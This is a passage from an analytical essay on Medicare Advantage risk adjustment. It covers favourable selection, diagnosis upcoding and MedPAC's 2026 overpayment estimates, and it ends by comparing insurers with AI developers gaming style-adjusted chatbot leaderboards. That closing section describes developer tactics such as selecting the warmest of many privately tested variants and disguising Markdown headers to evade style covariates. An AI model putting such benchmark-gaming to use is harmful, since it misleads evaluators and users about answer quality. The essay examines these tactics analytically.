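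One disease category suggests how insurers could find such people. It combines breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women in this category, but not men, became more likely to join private plans. This pattern is consistent with targeted advertising, but it doesn't show that any insurer set out to recruit women with breast cancer.

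Brown and colleagues based an estimate for all members on deaths, which the survey records for everyone and which predict spending better than the risk score does. They compared members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare who had the same risk score under the formula then in force. Private-plan members already had a lower death rate before the reform, and the gap widened by 0.6 percentage points afterward. Converted into medical costs, this increase is an extra overpayment of $317 per member per year, or about 4% of average spending in traditional Medicare.

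The government also raised its general payment rates in the same years, partly to compensate insurers for the new formula. Including those increases, which the $317 figure leaves out, overpayment rose by between $736 and $988. The total for 2006 is less certain. Brown and colleagues estimated it at $23 billion in a May 2011 draft and $30 billion in their working paper. In the published abstract, they report only that they found no evidence of a net reduction.

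Updating the formula could increase overpayments, because CMS refits the regression on people who remain in traditional Medicare. In the example, once people in remission have left, every remaining cancer patient costs 13. A new regression would set the payment for cancer at 13, and the overpayment for a member in remission would double from 3.5 to 7. Brown and colleagues suggest that CMS could instead cut the payment for a diagnosis when patients with it start to leave traditional Medicare.

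### Evidence that selection declined

*How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, Price and colleagues, 2014) provides the main opposing evidence. It estimates a version of the same spending equation on a 20% sample of Medicare claims, which includes nearly a million moves into private plans between 2001 and 2010. Newhouse disclosed that he was a director of Aetna, which sells such plans.

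Before the reform, people who moved in 2001 and 2002 had cost an average of $284 less than stayers with the same risk score. Those who moved from 2006 to 2010 had cost $320 less, and the $36 difference could easily be due to chance. Selection within a risk score increased between 2003 and 2005, as Brown and colleagues had found, but then fell back.

The timing of that increase fits the theory poorly. The old demographic formula still determined 70%, 50% and 25% of the payment in the three years of the phase-in. Newhouse and colleagues point out that a cheap patient with an expensive diagnosis might well have lost the insurer money during those years. If insurers were responding to the new formula, selection within a score should have been strongest once that formula determined the whole payment.

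To estimate what the old formula would have missed, Newhouse and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex and found that movers in 2001 and 2002 cost $1,964 less than stayers. The $320 difference left after the reform is 84% smaller. The new formula may not explain the whole reduction, because in 2006 Medicare also began to restrict when members could leave a private plan. Before then, someone who became ill could return to traditional Medicare at the end of any month.

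The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. Brown and colleagues' data end in 2006, so their "after" period nearly matches the phase-in, when both research teams found more selection. Their sample is also far smaller, and a 95% interval around their $1,218 estimate runs from about $30 to $2,400.

They also studied different people. Newhouse and colleagues left out people who had first qualified through disability, people in institutions, and people who also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. These exclusions made their sample more uniform, but the excluded groups have higher average costs, and Brown and colleagues' model predicts the most selection where costs vary most.

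Higher payments may also explain the later decline. From 2007 to 2009, the government set payments at 113–114% of the cost of traditional Medicare, up from 108% during the phase-in. If every payment in the three-group example were 20% higher, an insurer would earn 4.8 by accepting one person from each group and 3.4 by seeking out one person in remission, so it would stop selecting, but only because the government was overpaying for everyone.

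Newhouse and colleagues doubt that insurers can select members very precisely. They had earlier found that one insurer's profit margins varied by 160 percentage points across 48 diagnosis groups, yet its members were spread across those groups in almost the same proportions as people in traditional Medicare. They suggest that some of the remaining selection comes from patients' own choices, since people who see many doctors may prefer traditional Medicare's wider choice. Their evidence is stronger for the years after the phase-in, and it gives little support to the claim that adjustment permanently worsened selection on excluded characteristics.

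### Recording more diagnoses

The spending comparisons in both studies used risk scores from before people joined a private plan, so they do not show how the scores changed afterwards. Brown and colleagues also had CMS's own scores for all members from 2004 to 2006, a period when the average score rose by 12% in private plans and by 1% in traditional Medicare. Some of that rise may come from sicker people joining, but an insurer can also raise its payment by recording more diagnoses for the members it already has. For example, it might record "diabetes with complications" where a doctor in traditional Medicare would record only "diabetes". The comparison of deaths used CMS's scores, so part of the $317 may reflect extra recording instead of selection.

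*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that members of private plans have risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. Plans with close ties to doctors, such as those that doctors own, recorded diagnoses most intensely. This makes sense because the insurer wants the extra diagnoses but usually depends on doctors to supply them.

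Not all of the extra diagnoses are false. MedPAC notes that doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every condition, so private plans' records may be more complete. But the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that it added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018, according to KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026). It admitted no wrongdoing. *Congressional Report and Aetna Settlement Renew Questions About Billions in Taxpayer Spending*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over similar allegations. Federal officials alleged that Aetna had submitted diagnoses of morbid obesity for patients whose recorded body-mass index did not support them.

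In UT Austin (2015), the university's account of the research, Geruso says risk adjustment is necessary because insurers would otherwise design plans only for patients who are cheap to cover. He recommends giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, much as Frankel and Kartik suggested for manipulable data in general. But the formula would then compensate insurers less fully for patients who really have those conditions.

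### Overpayments in 2026

MedPAC estimates that the government will pay 14% more for members of private plans in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare:

| Source of the difference | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection | +57 |
| More intensive recording of diagnoses | +22 |
| Everything else | −3 |
| Total | +76 |

MedPAC's $57 billion selection figure is about $1,600 per member if there are 35 million members, or five times Newhouse and colleagues' $320. The two are not directly comparable, because the $320 is in 2007 dollars and covers only recent movers from the healthier part of the Medicare population. MedPAC also counts any reason members would cost less than their scores predict, including reluctance to see doctors. The $57 billion therefore measures what the formula misses, and only an unknown part of it is a response by insurers.

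A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an overall difference of 20% for 2025. It attributes the fall mainly to newer data and to Version 28, a revision of the formula that CMS designed to reduce differences in recording. MedPAC estimates that the revision lowered the excess in private plans' risk scores by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years from 2024. This is good evidence that revising a formula can reduce a known form of gaming. Insurers' spending on extra benefits for members didn't fall, and the payments that fund those benefits reached a record high in 2026.

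MedPAC projects that private plans' risk scores will still be about 10% too high in 2026. CMS deducts the legal minimum of 5.9% from every plan's scores, which leaves an excess of about 4%. The uniform deduction, like a single style coefficient, corrects too much for some participants and too little for others. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the deduction, while eight insurers had an average excess of more than 20%.

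Insurers dispute both parts of the estimate. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the excess from recording at 1.5–2%. If that figure is comparable to MedPAC's 4%, recording would cost about $8–11 billion instead of $22 billion, and the total would still exceed $60 billion.

The objection to the selection estimate could therefore matter more. The consultancy FTI Consulting argues that MedPAC ignores insurers' bids and so probably overstates what selection costs taxpayers. Insurers have submitted bids since 2006, and when a bid is below the government's benchmark for the area, the government keeps part of the difference. An insurer with unusually low-cost members can afford to bid less, which would return some of its gain from selection to the government.

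MedPAC calls its selection estimates reasonably robust, though it acknowledged that estimating selection and recording raises several difficult analytic issues (MedPAC, 2024). The dispute continued in September 2026, when MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates at the Alliance's own conference (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

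In January 2026, CMS tried to restrict the gaming directly by proposing limits on "chart reviews", in which insurers search patients' records for further diagnoses. Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, told KIOS that the proposal was mildly encouraging but he suspected insurers might eventually find a way around it. By September, the administration had weakened or dropped some of its biggest proposed reforms of the programme, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Oz*.

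### Comparing insurers with developers

An AI developer on a style-adjusted leaderboard is in much the same position as an insurer after 2004. It knows which features the regression includes, can change what it submits, and can still gain from whatever the regression leaves out. Private testing is the closest counterpart to an insurer choosing its members. A developer can release the warmest of 27 variants without necessarily improving its answers, just as an insurer can attract patients who cost less to treat without making anyone healthier.

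Insurers want recorded diagnoses to overstate how sick their patients are, but a developer gaming the style covariates would want them to understate how styled its answers look to voters. It could, for instance, replace Markdown headers with short lines in capital letters, which a header count would miss. Length is harder to disguise, because almost anything a voter reads adds to the token count.

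Some of the Medicare mechanisms have no obvious counterpart in style adjustment. Overpayments could rise after risk adjustment because medical costs vary more among people with high risk scores, but there is no particular reason to expect style features left out of the regression to vary more among long answers. Refitting the regression is also less risky for a leaderboard because an arena keeps the votes on every model, including those changed in response to the adjustment, while CMS loses low-cost patients from its data when they join private plans.

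The biggest difference between risk adjustment and style adjustment is that medical spending is recorded. CMS has spending records for people in traditional Medicare, so researchers can compare what someone spent before switching to a private plan with the prediction and express the error in dollars. The comparison is imperfect because private plans' own records are incomplete, but it uses information that the risk score didn't supply. Most chatbot answers have no such later measurement. Tests can check whether a program runs or a calculation is right, but when a warm reply to someone asking for advice wins a vote, the arena usually has no record of whether the advice was good.
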